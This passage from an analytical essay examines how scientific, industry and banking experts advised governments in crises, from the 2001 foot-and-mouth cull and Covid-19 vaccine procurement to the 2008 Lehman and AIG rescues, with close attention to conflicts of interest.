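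Sir David King, who had succeeded May as chief scientific adviser a few months earlier, turned to outside experts. Private Eye's *Not the foot and mouth*, a hostile account, gives a detailed timeline. On 6 March Sir John Krebs, head of the Food Standards Agency, arranged for Roy Anderson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, to present computer results showing that the epidemic was out of control. Five days later the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, said it was under control. On 14 March Krebs had the ministry hand its data to Anderson. King took charge on 21 March and made Anderson his chief adviser on the disease the next day. For six weeks King saw the prime minister at least once a day, and he took the lead in explaining the government's response to the media.

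The modellers based their case for a wider cull on how many other farms each infected farm infects. If the number is 1.5, ten infected farms infect 15 more, which infect about 22. If slaughter cuts it to 0.8, ten infect eight, which infect about six, and the epidemic dies out. Animals can pass on the virus before they look ill, so by the time a vet confirms a case, the farm next door may already be spreading it. The Imperial team concluded that the government should kill all susceptible animals on infected farms within 24 hours and those on neighbouring farms within 48. The government officially introduced this "contiguous cull" on 27 March. From 26 April it allowed exemptions for some cattle and rare breeds, and officials never carried out the cull in full.

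Specialists in the disease objected to how King's Science Group had reached this policy. In Vet Times' *Lessons to be learned from foot and mouth outbreaks*, one of the group's two experts from Pirbright, the government-funded laboratory that studied the virus, recalls that four teams of modellers dominated the group, while he and his colleague Paul Kitching were "spectators" for long periods. David Shannon, the agriculture ministry's chief scientist, thought a formally constituted scientific committee would have looked very different. Kitching's later paper, *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, criticises the government for basing the cull on "unvalidated predictive models", meaning nobody had shown beforehand that they could forecast such an epidemic correctly. A model could treat every neighbouring farm as a similar risk, even where a vet on the spot might know that a hill or a river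 separated two herds.

These critics had professional pride at stake, since the modellers had displaced them, but one of them, Alex Donaldson, who headed the Pirbright laboratory, also offered evidence that the policy was unnecessary. *Destructive tension*, by Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues, concluded that traditional measures had already brought the spread under control seven days before the contiguous cull began. A speaker at a 2002 debate, summarised by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2002), similarly argued that the cull could not have caused the downturn, because instructions for it reached the disease control centres eight days after the epidemic peaked. Another speaker noted that very few of the neighbouring farms later tested positive.

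Private Eye gives 31 March, four days after the cull's official start, as the worst day for new outbreaks. That fits the dates above, because outbreaks are reported only after animals fall ill, so infections would have peaked earlier. Defenders of the cull replied at the debate that few positive tests were to be expected. They also cited the official inquiry led by Iain Anderson, a businessman unrelated to the modeller, which had agreed that the cull worked. Low numbers of positive tests are weak evidence against a cull, because it can succeed by removing a few infected herds among many healthy ones. The critics' point about timing is stronger, and makes it unlikely that the contiguous cull turned the epidemic around, though the cull may still have shortened it.

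Whoever was right about the cull, King had combined roles that make it harder to change course. He chose the modellers, carried their conclusion to the prime minister and defended it on television. This gave the prime minister one clear source of advice while his own ministry was struggling, but the disease specialists had no comparable route to him. The network was also small. Anderson had co-written a standard book on infectious diseases with May, King's predecessor. SAGE later faced the same complaint about recruiting familiar people.

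The modellers did not stand to gain from the slaughter, but the farming industry had a direct interest in how the government fought the disease. The Pirbright expert blames opposition from the National Farmers' Union and food companies for the decision not to vaccinate. Ben Gill, the union's president, pleaded with Tony Blair on 20 March to speed up slaughter. Many farmers were losing their herds and had good reason to give the prime minister their view. But they could do so without sitting on the Science Group, so a declaration of interests by its members would not have revealed the farmers' influence to the public.

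### Advice on Tokyo, 2011

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan, and SAGE advised the British government as it decided whether to tell its nationals to leave Tokyo, well over 200 kilometres away. SAGE's experts could not know exactly what was happening inside the reactors, so Beddington, who chaired the group, asked them for a reasonable worst case. This was a meltdown and an explosion that threw radioactive material about 500 metres into the air. At Chernobyl in 1986, a long fire had carried it many times higher and therefore much further.

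Beddington told the British embassy in a conference call that even in this case the serious danger would stay within about 30 kilometres of the plant, so people in Tokyo did not need to leave because of radiation. The Foreign Office nevertheless advised British nationals to consider leaving Tokyo, citing possible disruption to transport and supplies as well as the plant. Officials had weighed the scientific advice alongside other concerns, as the guidelines allow, but a frightened resident could easily have thought the two messages contradicted each other.

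SAGE had no stake in the plant, and its method made it less dependent on the people who did. Its experts assumed conditions worse than the operator was likely to report, so they could answer the question about Tokyo without first establishing the state of each reactor. Japan's own crisis team had to control the reactors, so it could not do without that information. Other British officials were less detached. In June 2011 the *Guardian* published emails in which staff at the business and energy departments worked with nuclear companies on a public message to limit the damage to plans for new British reactors.

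### "Following the science"

In 2020 Vallance and Whitty took SAGE's view to COBR and the prime minister, then appeared beside him at televised press conferences. This let the public hear the advisers directly, an improvement on the handling of BSE, but it also made them look as if they had shared in making his decisions. Ministers were not hearing two independent summaries, which weakened the safeguard of having two advisers who could correct each other. The two men co-chaired SAGE and approved the same minutes, and Whitty had been interim chief scientific adviser in 2017–18.

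Ministers said they were "following the science" so often that BBC News called it a mantra. The phrase misdescribed how decisions were made, because under the 2010 guidelines departments are responsible for policy, and scientific advice is one consideration alongside social, political, economic and ethical ones. It also added to the false impression, which Hallett's inquiry criticised, that SAGE alone was behind the decisions, so scientists took the blame for choices they had no authority to make.

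Ministers clearly did not follow the science on Eat Out to Help Out, the August 2020 scheme that subsidised restaurant meals. Vallance told the inquiry that the government had not consulted him before announcing it. Whitty called it "eat out to help out the virus", and Vallance thought it "highly likely" to have fuelled deaths. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, defended it as a way of preventing "devastating" job losses and denied that it had caused the second wave. A chancellor may reasonably put jobs first, but the guidelines also tell departments to explain publicly any decision that appears inconsistent with scientific advice, which they cannot do if they have not asked for the advice.

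The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised more than the slogan. Its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* reported that all four UK governments had failed to appreciate the scale of the threat. The UK Government's list of pandemic failures includes the failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy in a transparent, methodical way. A chief scientific adviser can explain the evidence well but still be unable to make ministers act on it or stop them from claiming that they have.

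### Vallance's GSK shares

Before joining the government in 2018, Vallance ran research and development at the drug company GSK. In July 2020 GSK and the French firm Sanofi agreed to supply Britain with up to 60 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine that they were still developing. In September the *Telegraph* revealed that Vallance held a deferred bonus of 43,111 GSK shares. *UK's chief scientific adviser has £600k shareholding in firm* (Peat, 2020) reported that these were worth about £600,000 and that he had already sold GSK shares worth more than £5 million.

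Vallance was also close to the government's choice of vaccines. Ministers had put him in charge of the new Vaccine Taskforce in April, according to *Conflicts of interest among the UK government's covid-19 advisers*, an article in the *BMJ*. Kate Bingham became its chair the following month, but Vallance was still chairing the government's expert advisory panel on vaccines when the story broke.

The government replied that it had taken appropriate steps to manage Vallance's interests when he was appointed, and that ministers made the commercial decisions on buying vaccines without his input. The Jersey Evening Post's *No conflict of interest in Vallance holding vaccine company shares* (2020) reported that Matt Hancock, the health secretary, denied there was a conflict and said it was wrong to suggest that Vallance was doing less than his best against the virus. But Hancock told a radio interviewer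 that he had learned of the shares from the newspapers, according to The New European's *Matt Hancock defends Patrick Vallance over vaccine company shares*. A former Conservative cabinet minister thought that Vallance should have disclosed them.

The government had a reasonable answer to the charge that Vallance might enrich himself. A 10% rise in GSK's share price would have added about £60,000 to his holding, but a single contract for an unproven vaccine was unlikely to raise the price of such a large company's shares that much. The government had also ordered vaccines from other firms. No evidence has emerged that the shares changed his advice.

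The reply was less convincing on Vallance's role in the process. According to the reply, he had no part in the final decision on contracts, but the advisory panel worked at an earlier stage, where experts judge which vaccines look promising. Bias at that stage would be harder to detect than bias in the price. Hancock defended Vallance's character, but the objection was to an arrangement that would also have to work with a less scrupulous adviser.

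The failure to tell Hancock was the most serious weakness. Under the 2010 guidelines, a declaration of conflicts of interest should be available to anyone who might rely on the advice, which plainly includes a health secretary buying vaccines in a pandemic. Even if the officials who handled Vallance's appointment knew of his conflict, Hancock had not been told, so he could not discount Vallance's advice or ask for a second opinion on GSK.

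Vallance had to hold his GSK shares until March 2021. The government could have asked GSK to replace them with a fixed cash sum, or kept him out of discussions that compared GSK's vaccine with its rivals'. Removing him from vaccine work altogether would have deprived the government of his inside knowledge of how companies develop medicines. Telling the ministers concerned and publishing the interest would have taken little effort. The government published its register of SAGE participants' interests only after this dispute and wider calls for transparency, as Research Professional News reported.

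### The rules that now apply

The way the government recruits chief scientific advisers makes similar conflicts likely. Under the Government Office for Science's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials*, updated in March 2025, departments should usually appoint a distinguished scientist or engineer from outside, often from academia or industry, for three to five years. Candidates should also be able to spot business opportunities. People from academia or industry often have shares, patents or a former employer to return to.

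Yet the guidance contains no section on shareholdings or outside interests. It refers advisers to the Civil Service Code and the Seven Principles of Public Life, which require holders of public office to declare and resolve their interests. Under the more specific Civil Service Management Code, departments must require staff to declare any shares whose value they could increase through their official position, and staff must follow instructions on keeping, selling or managing them. The Council for Science and Technology, which the chief scientific adviser co-chairs, has an annex on handling conflicts of interest in its *CST ways of working* (2024), but the council gives the prime minister strategic advice and does not run emergencies.

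These rules leave most of the judgment to the adviser's own department. The Management Code sets no period for limiting work that concerns a former employer, whereas the European Medicines Agency sets three years, which would have covered Vallance throughout 2020. Under the Code, the declaration must also go to the adviser's department, so a minister in another department, as Hancock was, may depend on somebody deciding to pass it on.

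## Advisers with drug-industry ties in the 2009 and 2020 pandemics

Most people who know how to develop a flu drug or mass-produce a vaccine have worked for, or taken money from, the companies that do it. The problem raised by Vallance's GSK shares therefore returns with every pandemic. In 2009, experts with industry ties sat on advisory committees. In 2020, the US and British governments went further and each asked someone from the drug industry to lead its search for a Covid-19 vaccine.

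### An unnamed committee

A new strain of H1N1 influenza, soon known as swine flu, spread from Mexico and the United States in spring 2009. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency after hearing from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, convened the first such committee on 25 April 2009 and declared an emergency the same day. On 11 June, after consulting it again, she raised the alert to phase 6, the WHO's term for a pandemic.

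Her announcement was worth money to vaccine makers because several governments, including Britain's, had signed supply contracts that a phase 6 declaration would activate. Yet the WHO named only the committee's chair, the Australian virologist John Mackenzie. To protect the other members from commercial and political pressure, it kept their names secret until the pandemic was over. Vallance later made a similar argument about SAGE.

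Suspicion grew as the pandemic turned out milder than planners had feared. By August 2010 the WHO had recorded about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths, though researchers later estimated the true toll at between 150,000 and 575,000. By then governments also had large stocks of vaccine they did not need.

In June 2010 Deborah Cohen of the *BMJ* and Philip Carter of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London non-profit, published *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*. Their best-documented finding concerned 2004 WHO guidance that encouraged governments to consider stockpiling antiviral drugs. Three of the experts who wrote parts of it, Fred Hayden, Arnold Monto and Karl Nicholson, had taken payments from Roche or GSK, the makers of Tamiflu and Relenza. They had disclosed such ties in other publications, but the WHO did not mention the ties in the guidance. Cohen and Carter also complained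 that nobody outside the WHO could check the Emergency Committee for similar ties while its membership was secret.

Chan replied in an open letter that commercial interests had "not for one second" entered her decision-making. That August, the WHO published the members' names and declared interests. The members included Monto, who had consultancies with several makers of flu drugs and vaccines, and Neil Ferguson, later a SAGE modeller, who had advised Roche and GSK until 2007. The WHO had known of these interests and had not thought them serious enough to exclude anyone.

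### What the Fineberg review found

The WHO had by then asked a review committee to examine its handling of the pandemic. The committee, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported to the World Health Assembly in May 2011. Its members read internal documents and interviewed WHO staff and Emergency Committee members. The reviewers found "no evidence of malfeasance", and no sign that companies had influenced, or tried to influence, the WHO's advice or decisions.

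They were much harder on the WHO's procedures. In their view, secrecy might suit a committee that met for a single day but was inappropriate for one that served for more than a year, and the WHO did not handle its advisers' conflicts of interest openly or systematically enough. They also criticised its inconsistent descriptions of a pandemic. One of its web pages had referred to enormous numbers of deaths, while the formal phases depended only on how widely a virus had spread. When the WHO changed the page in the middle of the outbreak, critics took this to mean that it had lowered the threshold for a pandemic.

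The review was not fully independent, because under the regulations the Director-General appoints the committee that judges her conduct. Absence of evidence also counts for less when the suspected influence is on how experts think, because an expert can come to share a company's view of flu drugs without any incriminating correspondence. But the dates separately support the review's conclusion. By 11 June the WHO had reports of nearly 30,000 cases in 74 countries, and the test for phase 6 was sustained spread in two of its regions. In May several governments, including Britain's, had pressed Chan to consider severity before declaring a pandemic. If anything, she waited longer than the written test required, which is hard to reconcile with a committee rushing to activate vaccine contracts.

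The 2004 guidance is the more troubling case. It concerned whether governments should buy two companies' products, and the WHO prepared it outside an emergency, with ample time to publish the experts' interests or find a rival reviewer. Cohen and Carter proved that the ties existed and that the WHO did not tell readers of the guidance about them, but not that experts without such ties would have written anything different.

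### British advisers in 2009

In Britain, the dispute centred on Sir Roy Anderson, the modeller behind the foot-and-mouth cull. He sat on SAGE in 2009 while he was a paid non-executive director of GSK, which was selling the government both vaccine and Relenza. GSK responded to press criticism by saying that he had declared the interest and did not attend meetings about buying drugs or vaccines.

Details about another adviser, Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, became easy to find only when the government published its Covid-era register. The *SAGE COVID-19 register of participants’ interests* records that he took part in the swine flu SAGE in 2009 and 2010, did consultancy and advisory work on influenza for GSK, Baxter and Roche between 2007 and 2010, and received a research grant from Roche in 2010. GSK and Baxter supplied the government's swine flu vaccine. Earlier in his career he had worked for SmithKline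 Beecham, which became part of GSK, then for Roche and the vaccine company Sanofi-Pasteur MSD.

These entries show that Van-Tam had ties to the main suppliers in the years he advised on the pandemic. They give no amounts or months, so an engagement may have ended before SAGE first met. They also don't record what he told officials in 2009, so they don't prove that he concealed anything. His career illustrates how small the pool of experts is. He had worked on flu for years inside and outside companies, and by 2020 he was England's deputy chief medical officer and helped lead the first version of the Vaccine Taskforce.

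### Moncef Slaoui and Operation Warp Speed

On 15 May 2020 President Trump named Moncef Slaoui chief adviser to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. Slaoui, an immunologist, had run GSK's vaccines business until 2017 and was on the board of Moderna, which the government had already promised up to $483 million for its vaccine. General Gustave Perna ran the programme's operations alongside him.

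Slaoui served as a contractor for a fee of one dollar. Because he was a contractor, the ethics rules for federal employees did not apply to him. Those rules require even temporary employees to report their finances to ethics officials, and make it a crime for them to work on matters that affect their own holdings unless officials grant a waiver. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that the arrangement let the head of a vast public programme avoid the law written for such cases.

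Slaoui resigned from Moderna's board but initially kept his stock options. On 18 May, the Monday after his appointment, Moderna announced promising early results, and the options rose by about $2.4 million to $12.4 million. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the holding "a huge conflict of interest". Slaoui sold the options and promised to give the gain since his appointment to cancer research.

He refused to sell his GSK shares, which were worth about $10 million and he described as his retirement, but he promised to donate any increase in their value. In July Warp Speed agreed to pay Sanofi and GSK up to $2.1 billion to develop and supply a vaccine.

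An adviser who promises to donate any gains from his shares no longer benefits when the price rises, but he still loses when it falls, so he has a reason to spare the company a rejection. Selling the shares would have removed both incentives. The government accepted the weaker terms because it wanted this particular man and he had said he would not come otherwise, which is bargaining power that the scarcest experts have in an emergency.

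It is less clear that the shares affected any decision. The Sanofi-GSK vaccine used an established method, in which a protein from the virus provokes the immune response and GSK's additive strengthens it. Britain, Canada and the European Union also ordered it. The British order is weaker evidence because Vallance held GSK shares too, but neither man was advising Canada or the EU. The Canadian and EU orders suggest that an American adviser with no GSK shares could easily have chosen the same vaccine.

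Slaoui's knowledge showed most clearly in the programme's design. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 2020, he and his colleague Matthew Hepburn explained that Warp Speed planned to back two vaccines in each of four technologies, so that it could still succeed if one technology failed. By then it had announced six of the eight vaccines, covering three of the technologies. Companies would also begin large-scale manufacturing before their trials had finished. A firm spending its own money normally waits, because most experimental vaccines fail and the factory would be wasted. By paying for doses in advance, the government took on that risk and saved months without shortening the main safety trials. In early 2021 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, reported that five of the six vaccines, all but Sanofi and GSK's, had reached large trials and that regulators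 had authorised two.

### Kate Bingham's terms

Britain's equivalent was Kate Bingham, the unpaid chair of the Vaccine Taskforce, a temporary unit in the business department that the government later used as the model for an AI taskforce. She was, and still is, a managing partner of SV Health Investors, a firm that builds and invests in biotechnology companies. Bingham (2025) recalls in *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* that Hancock offered her the job on 5 May 2020 at Johnson's request. She accepted the next day on conditions that included a direct reporting line to the prime minister, a dedicated budget and a six-month term.

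Bingham's short term protected her firm as well as her time. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in oral evidence (2025) that SV had just raised a new fund in which she was a "key person", so the investors could suspend it if she stayed away. Everybody therefore knew from the start that she would return to biotechnology investing by the end of the year. Her position resembled a secondment, though her contract was with the government alone.

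Before she started, health department officials examined her activities in companies and SV's funds, and the Cabinet Office approved the result. She also completed a declaration for the business department and updated it while she served. She left the board of Alchemab, a biotechnology company, and an advisory board on Oxford University's spin-out companies, partly to free up time. SV agreed that none of its funds would invest in Covid-19 vaccine companies while she was chair.

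SV managed International Biotechnology Trust, a listed trust whose investors compared its results with an index of biotechnology shares. Under the restriction, the trust stopped buying and selling vaccine shares during 2020 and for 12 months after Bingham left. Vaccine shares pushed the index up sharply in that period, and the trust could not adjust its holdings to keep pace.

Bingham's terms covered more of her possible gains than Slaoui's did of his, including gains after she left, when she would still have known things that other investors did not. They also had a gap, because a trading ban stops a fund from profiting by inside knowledge, but any vaccine shares it already owns still rise or fall with the government's decisions.

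Bingham says that, as far as she knows, everyone in the taskforce went through the same review and "no one was involved with any COVID-19 vaccine companies". That is hard to reconcile with Vallance chairing the advisory panel while he held his GSK shares. Her statement may be true of the steering group she ran, if "involved" means a current job. The SAGE register also lists Paul Kellam, the virologist who was a vice president at Kymab, as a scientific adviser to the taskforce. The entry has no dates, so he may not have held both roles at once during Bingham's time.

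### Friends, ministers and suppliers

Bingham's appointment attracted criticism that had little to do with shares. There was no open competition, and she says she does not know exactly how ministers chose her. Her husband, Jesse Norman, was a Treasury minister, and she had been at university with Johnson, though she denies they were very close. She had known Vallance since 2006. While he ran research at GSK, he supported two companies her firm created from GSK's neuroscience work, and he later advised a dementia fund the firm manages. He approved her nomination to the taskforce's first advisory board, and she consulted him before agreeing to chair the taskforce.

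She recruited in much the same way. Clive Dix, her deputy, was executive chairman of the biotechnology company C4X Discovery when he contacted her in early May to offer help. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had known her for more than 15 years and that she had backed him to lead two other biotechnology companies. Dix in turn found people with current knowledge of the drug industry and personal connections in it. Recruiting through contacts got a capable team working within weeks, but it also repeated the narrow recruitment that critics saw in SAGE. Unlike SAGE's members, people in this network could expect to do business with one another afterwards.

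In November 2020 the *Sunday Times* reported that Bingham had shown investors at an online conference a list of vaccines the taskforce was following, and that the taskforce had spent £670,000 on public relations advisers. The government said officials had approved the presentation and that the information was already public. The reports embarrassed the taskforce but did not show that Bingham or her firm had profited.

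Personal connections looked far worse in the purchase of protective equipment such as masks and gowns. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported on this in July 2026, after its April report on vaccines (*Inquiry Module Reports*). It found that the government had wasted the equivalent of €11 billion on defective or unused equipment, and it criticised officials for fast-tracking offers from ministers' contacts (The Irish Times, *UK wasted €11bn on defective or unused PPE during pandemic*, 2026). In that scheme a minister's acquaintance could be the seller. Bingham's connections may have helped her get the post, but she was not selling anything to the taskforce, and people without a stake in her firm had to approve the taskforce's purchases.

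### What industry knowledge added

Vallance had set up the first advisory board because the civil servants working on vaccines had little experience of the drug industry and few contacts in it. Bingham blamed this on a general suspicion of industry in the civil service and years of failure to build relationships with vaccine companies. Companies in the BioIndustry Association, a trade body, had already begun working out how to scale up vaccine production in February 2020, before the government asked them to or offered a contract.

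The taskforce split the work so that industry specialists answered technical questions and civil servants handled the public money. Dix's team examined each vaccine company's data and chose which candidates to recommend. One of its members, Giovanni Della Cioppa, had run clinical trials for the vaccine businesses of Novartis and GSK, so he knew what regulators would want to see. Ian McCubbin, who had spent his career in medicines manufacturing, studied whether enough doses could be made. Once the specialists had outlined a deal, Maddy McTernan, a civil servant and lawyer who had also worked in the private sector, negotiated the contract. Nick Elliott, the director general, was responsible for making sure the taskforce followed the law and government procedure.

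Four of the steering group's 11 members came directly from industry: Bingham, Dix, McCubbin and Steve Bates. Bates ran the BioIndustry Association, and his seat is harder to justify than the others. He was there to give the industry's view and to advise on preparing the country for future pandemics, which partly meant advising on public investment in the sort of firms he represented. He could have given the same information as a witness rather than a member.

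Like Warp Speed, the taskforce paid early for several kinds of vaccine, because no one had produced a successful one against a human coronavirus. In December 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that the government had contracts for up to 267 million doses of five vaccines, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion, and provisional agreements for two more vaccines. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett called the vaccines one of the success stories of the pandemic. She credited the taskforce and the decision to fund vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, and recommended that the government set up an advisory panel of pharmaceutical experts.

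Counsel for Clinically Vulnerable Families, a group representing people at high risk from Covid-19, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that Bingham and Dix had shown "the gold standard of independence and impact". He contrasted their work with the slower and more bureaucratic programme for drug treatments. The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of putting industry figures in charge, because the vaccine programme also had more money and the prime minister's attention. Bingham had also deliberately left most treatments out of her remit, partly because of what she called "open warfare" between the business and health departments.

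The taskforce also fell short of some of its aims. Bingham told the inquiry that it had not provided antibodies for people whose immune systems cannot respond to a vaccine, and that it had done only "very modestly" in preparing Britain for the next pandemic, because nobody in government followed up its plans. She had criticised civil servants for relying on management consultants, because a department that always hires expertise never develops its own. A taskforce of volunteers with a six-month chair is open to the same objection. GSK's many connections with the taskforce did not guarantee it a contract. In its *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025), Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice cited Dix's account of a failed attempt to broker a deal for GSK to make Covid-19 vaccines in Britain.

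### Decisions neither could take alone

Bingham's direct line to the prime minister made her look more powerful than she was. The steering group could only recommend purchases. A committee of ministers made the large spending decisions, officials in the business department made the smaller ones, and the business secretary answered to Parliament for both. The independent medicines regulator decided whether a vaccine was safe and effective enough to use, and the health department ran the vaccination campaign. Bingham had little contact with Johnson, but found the direct line "worth its weight in gold" because it kept other ministers and officials from interfering.

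In the United States, Slaoui could recommend a vaccine, but government contracting officers signed the agreements, and the health and defence secretaries oversaw the programme. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, decided whether to authorise each vaccine after its outside advisers had debated the trial results in public. Peter Marks, the FDA's senior vaccine official, had helped create Warp Speed but left it in May 2020 so that he would not be judging vaccines he had helped promote. His withdrawal was arguably a stronger safeguard than anything in Slaoui's contract, because it kept authorisation decisions separate from the programme.

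These checks worked best against a bad vaccine. Enthusiasm from Slaoui or Bingham could not have changed the results of a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers. The checks were weaker if a biased adviser kept a good vaccine off the shortlist. The main protection then was that both programmes bought several vaccines from competing companies, so a government that wrongly excluded one would have lost one option out of six or seven. That protection is not available when an emergency allows only one choice.

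## Bankers in the financial rescues of 2008

On 16 September 2008 American officials had to decide, within a day, whether to lend to American International Group (AIG), one of the world's largest insurers, or let it go bankrupt. They could not back several candidates at once, as the vaccine programmes did. The trouble had begun with American mortgages, which banks had bundled into securities, rebundling many of those into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Once house prices fell, few people could say what a particular CDO was worth. On 7 September the government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that dominated the bundling of US mortgages. The following weekend the investment bank Merrill Lynch, close to collapse, agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and on 15 September its rival Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. In *Observations on the Financial Crisis*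 (2013), Hennessey and Lazear, both White House economic advisers at the time of the crisis, blame the panic that followed on the whole run of failures rather than on Lehman alone.

Officials needed people who could value these assets because a central bank is supposed to rescue only firms that are short of cash but solvent, and to take good security for its loans. The US Federal Reserve lends through regional Reserve Banks, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) handled most of the rescues. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Opportunities Exist to Strengthen Policies and Processes for Managing Emergency Assistance* (2011) that the Reserve Banks did not have enough expertise to evaluate what the rescued companies owned. Relying on AIG's own staff would not have solved the problem, because they were not much better informed. A second GAO audit, *Review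 of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011), found that estimates of the cash AIG needed rose from $20–40 billion to as much as $124 billion between 11 and 14 September.

### Former Goldman bankers and the Lehman weekend

Henry Paulson, the US Treasury secretary, had run the investment bank Goldman Sachs until 2006. He brought several former colleagues into the Treasury, including Neel Kashkari, whom he put in charge of the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the $700 billion rescue fund that Congress approved in October 2008. Paulson had sold his Goldman shares when he took office and promised to stay out of matters specific to the firm. In 2009 the *New York Times* reported that he had obtained a waiver of that promise on 17 September 2008, the day after the AIG loan, and that he had spoken to Goldman's chief executive about two dozen times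 that week.

The waiver shows why recusal works poorly in a financial crisis. Recusal works when an official can leave one question to a colleague, but in September 2008 almost every question affected Goldman, which was in danger. A Treasury secretary who could not discuss Goldman would have been of little use. But nobody outside the government knew of the waiver at the time, so no outsider could ask whether the calls were informing Paulson or giving Goldman influence over him.

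One of the former Goldman executives whom Paulson recruited oversaw AIG for the Treasury until late October. The *New York Times* reported in 2010 that he still owned Goldman shares while doing this work. Because the Treasury had hired him as a contractor, he did not have to disclose his holdings as an appointed official would have. Warp Speed later hired Slaoui under the same kind of contract.

On the evening of Friday 12 September, Paulson and Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, called the heads of Wall Street's largest firms to the New York Fed. They wanted the firms to finance the property assets that any buyer of Lehman would refuse to take. Teams of bankers spent the weekend going through Lehman's holdings. They had the right skills, and most of their firms traded with Lehman every day. If Lehman failed, those firms might gain business as its competitors but would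 lose money as its creditors.

Unlike ordinary advisers, the banks were being asked to put in their own money, so an optimistic valuation would have cost them something, and officials could learn from what they were willing to pay. By Sunday the banks had sketched a plan to support a purchase by Barclays, but the British regulator refused to approve the deal. Hennessey and Lazear say that the Fed and Treasury then had no way to save Lehman that was both legal and viable. Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, disputed this in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018), arguing that Lehman had enough collateral for a Fed loan and that officials had never done the analysis needed to conclude otherwise. If he is right, the chief executives' weekend at the New York Fed replaced work that the government's own staff should have done.

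### How a private loan became a public one

Over the same weekend, before the government rescued AIG, at least 14 firms and funds considered investing in the company or buying parts of it, including private equity investors, insurers and sovereign wealth funds. The GAO found that they had identified at least $30 billion, far short of the highest estimate of what AIG needed. One group offered to buy majority stakes in two of AIG's life insurance subsidiaries, but only if the Fed provided a $20 billion credit line, and AIG's board rejected the bid. Would-be investors told the GAO that such a deal would normally take at least four weeks.

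On 15 September the New York Fed assembled bankers from two large institutions to arrange a loan to AIG from a group of banks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, identified the two institutions as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs. Goldman was one of AIG's largest trading partners, and AIG owed it billions of dollars in collateral. Goldman therefore had an obvious reason to want AIG rescued, mostly with other lenders' money.

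Neil Barofsky was the special inspector general for TARP, a post Congress had created to oversee the fund. He told a House committee that the New York Fed had been confident of a private solution and had prepared no alternative (*Statement of Neil Barofsky*, 2010). When the banks decided against lending, the New York Fed essentially adopted their term sheet, raising the amount from $75 billion to $85 billion. AIG would pay an effective interest rate of more than 11% and give up about 80% of its ownership.

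Within days, New York Fed officials saw that the interest on these terms could itself lead credit rating agencies to downgrade AIG, which would oblige it to hand over more cash. Private lenders had written the terms to protect themselves, and they had no duty to keep the financial system stable. The New York Fed had asked the bankers to arrange a loan, not to advise on public policy, yet their document became the government's first policy towards AIG. The New York Fed's mistake was having no draft of its own to compare with theirs.

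### The bankers who advised Downing Street

In early October 2008, Gordon Brown's British government drew up a plan to put public capital directly into banks. Shriti Vadera, a business minister who had been an investment banker at UBS Warburg, worked on it with Treasury officials and a small group of bankers. The bankers included Peter Sands, the chief executive of Standard Chartered, his finance director Richard Meddings, and investment bankers from UBS. The government announced the scheme on 8 October, and on 13 October it committed £37 billion to Royal Bank of Scotland, Lloyds TSB and HBOS.

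Jenkins objected that such advisers had almost nobody in Downing Street to argue against them. The circle was narrow, and its members had interests. UBS needed a rescue from the Swiss authorities on 16 October, so it stood to gain from anything that calmed the markets. But the government did not take its main advice from the banks that were about to receive its money. Sands's bank, Standard Chartered, did most of its business in Asia and Africa and took none of the capital, so he could explain how a bank board would react to an offer without negotiating for his own shareholders.

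Britain's terms do not look like a gift to the industry either. The government charged 12% a year on the preference shares it bought, which pay a fixed return, while the US Treasury charged its banks 5% for the first five years. Bankers had influence in both countries, so their presence alone cannot explain why the US terms were so much easier. The difference may owe more to the governments' aims, because Paulson wanted healthy banks to join as well as weak ones and had to make the scheme attractive to them.

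### Paying AIG's counterparties in full

AIG's largest problem in the autumn of 2008 was a set of contracts called credit default swaps. A bank that owned a CDO paid AIG a regular fee, and AIG promised to cover the loss if the CDO failed. AIG also had to post cash as collateral when the CDO's market price fell. If a bank had insured a CDO with a face value of $100 and the price dropped to $40, AIG might have to post $60. It had to post more if its own credit rating fell. By November AIG had posted about $35 billion to the banks it had insured, its counterparties, and much of that money had come from the Fed's loan.

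The New York Fed decided to end the contracts by buying the CDOs. It lent $24.3 billion to a new company, Maiden Lane III, and AIG put in $5 billion borrowed from its existing credit line. Maiden Lane III paid the counterparties about $27.1 billion, the CDOs' market value, and they cancelled the swaps and kept the $35 billion in collateral that AIG had posted. In total they received $62.1 billion, the full face value of assets whose market price was less than half that. The GAO calculated that about 76% of the money came from the New York Fed. *Audit* (2009), a post on the blog Mind Over Market, lists the totals for individual banks from Barofsky's audit. Goldman's $14 billion consisted of $5.6 billion from Maiden Lane III and $8.4 billion in collateral.

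When the Fed's Board of Governors approved the scheme, it expected the New York Fed to negotiate a discount. Officials thought a discount was fair because the deal would give the banks cash immediately and free them from further exposure to a very weak insurer. An adviser to the New York Fed calculated three possible discounts that would have saved between $1.1 billion and $6.4 billion. A flat 2% discount on the face value came to about $1.3 billion.

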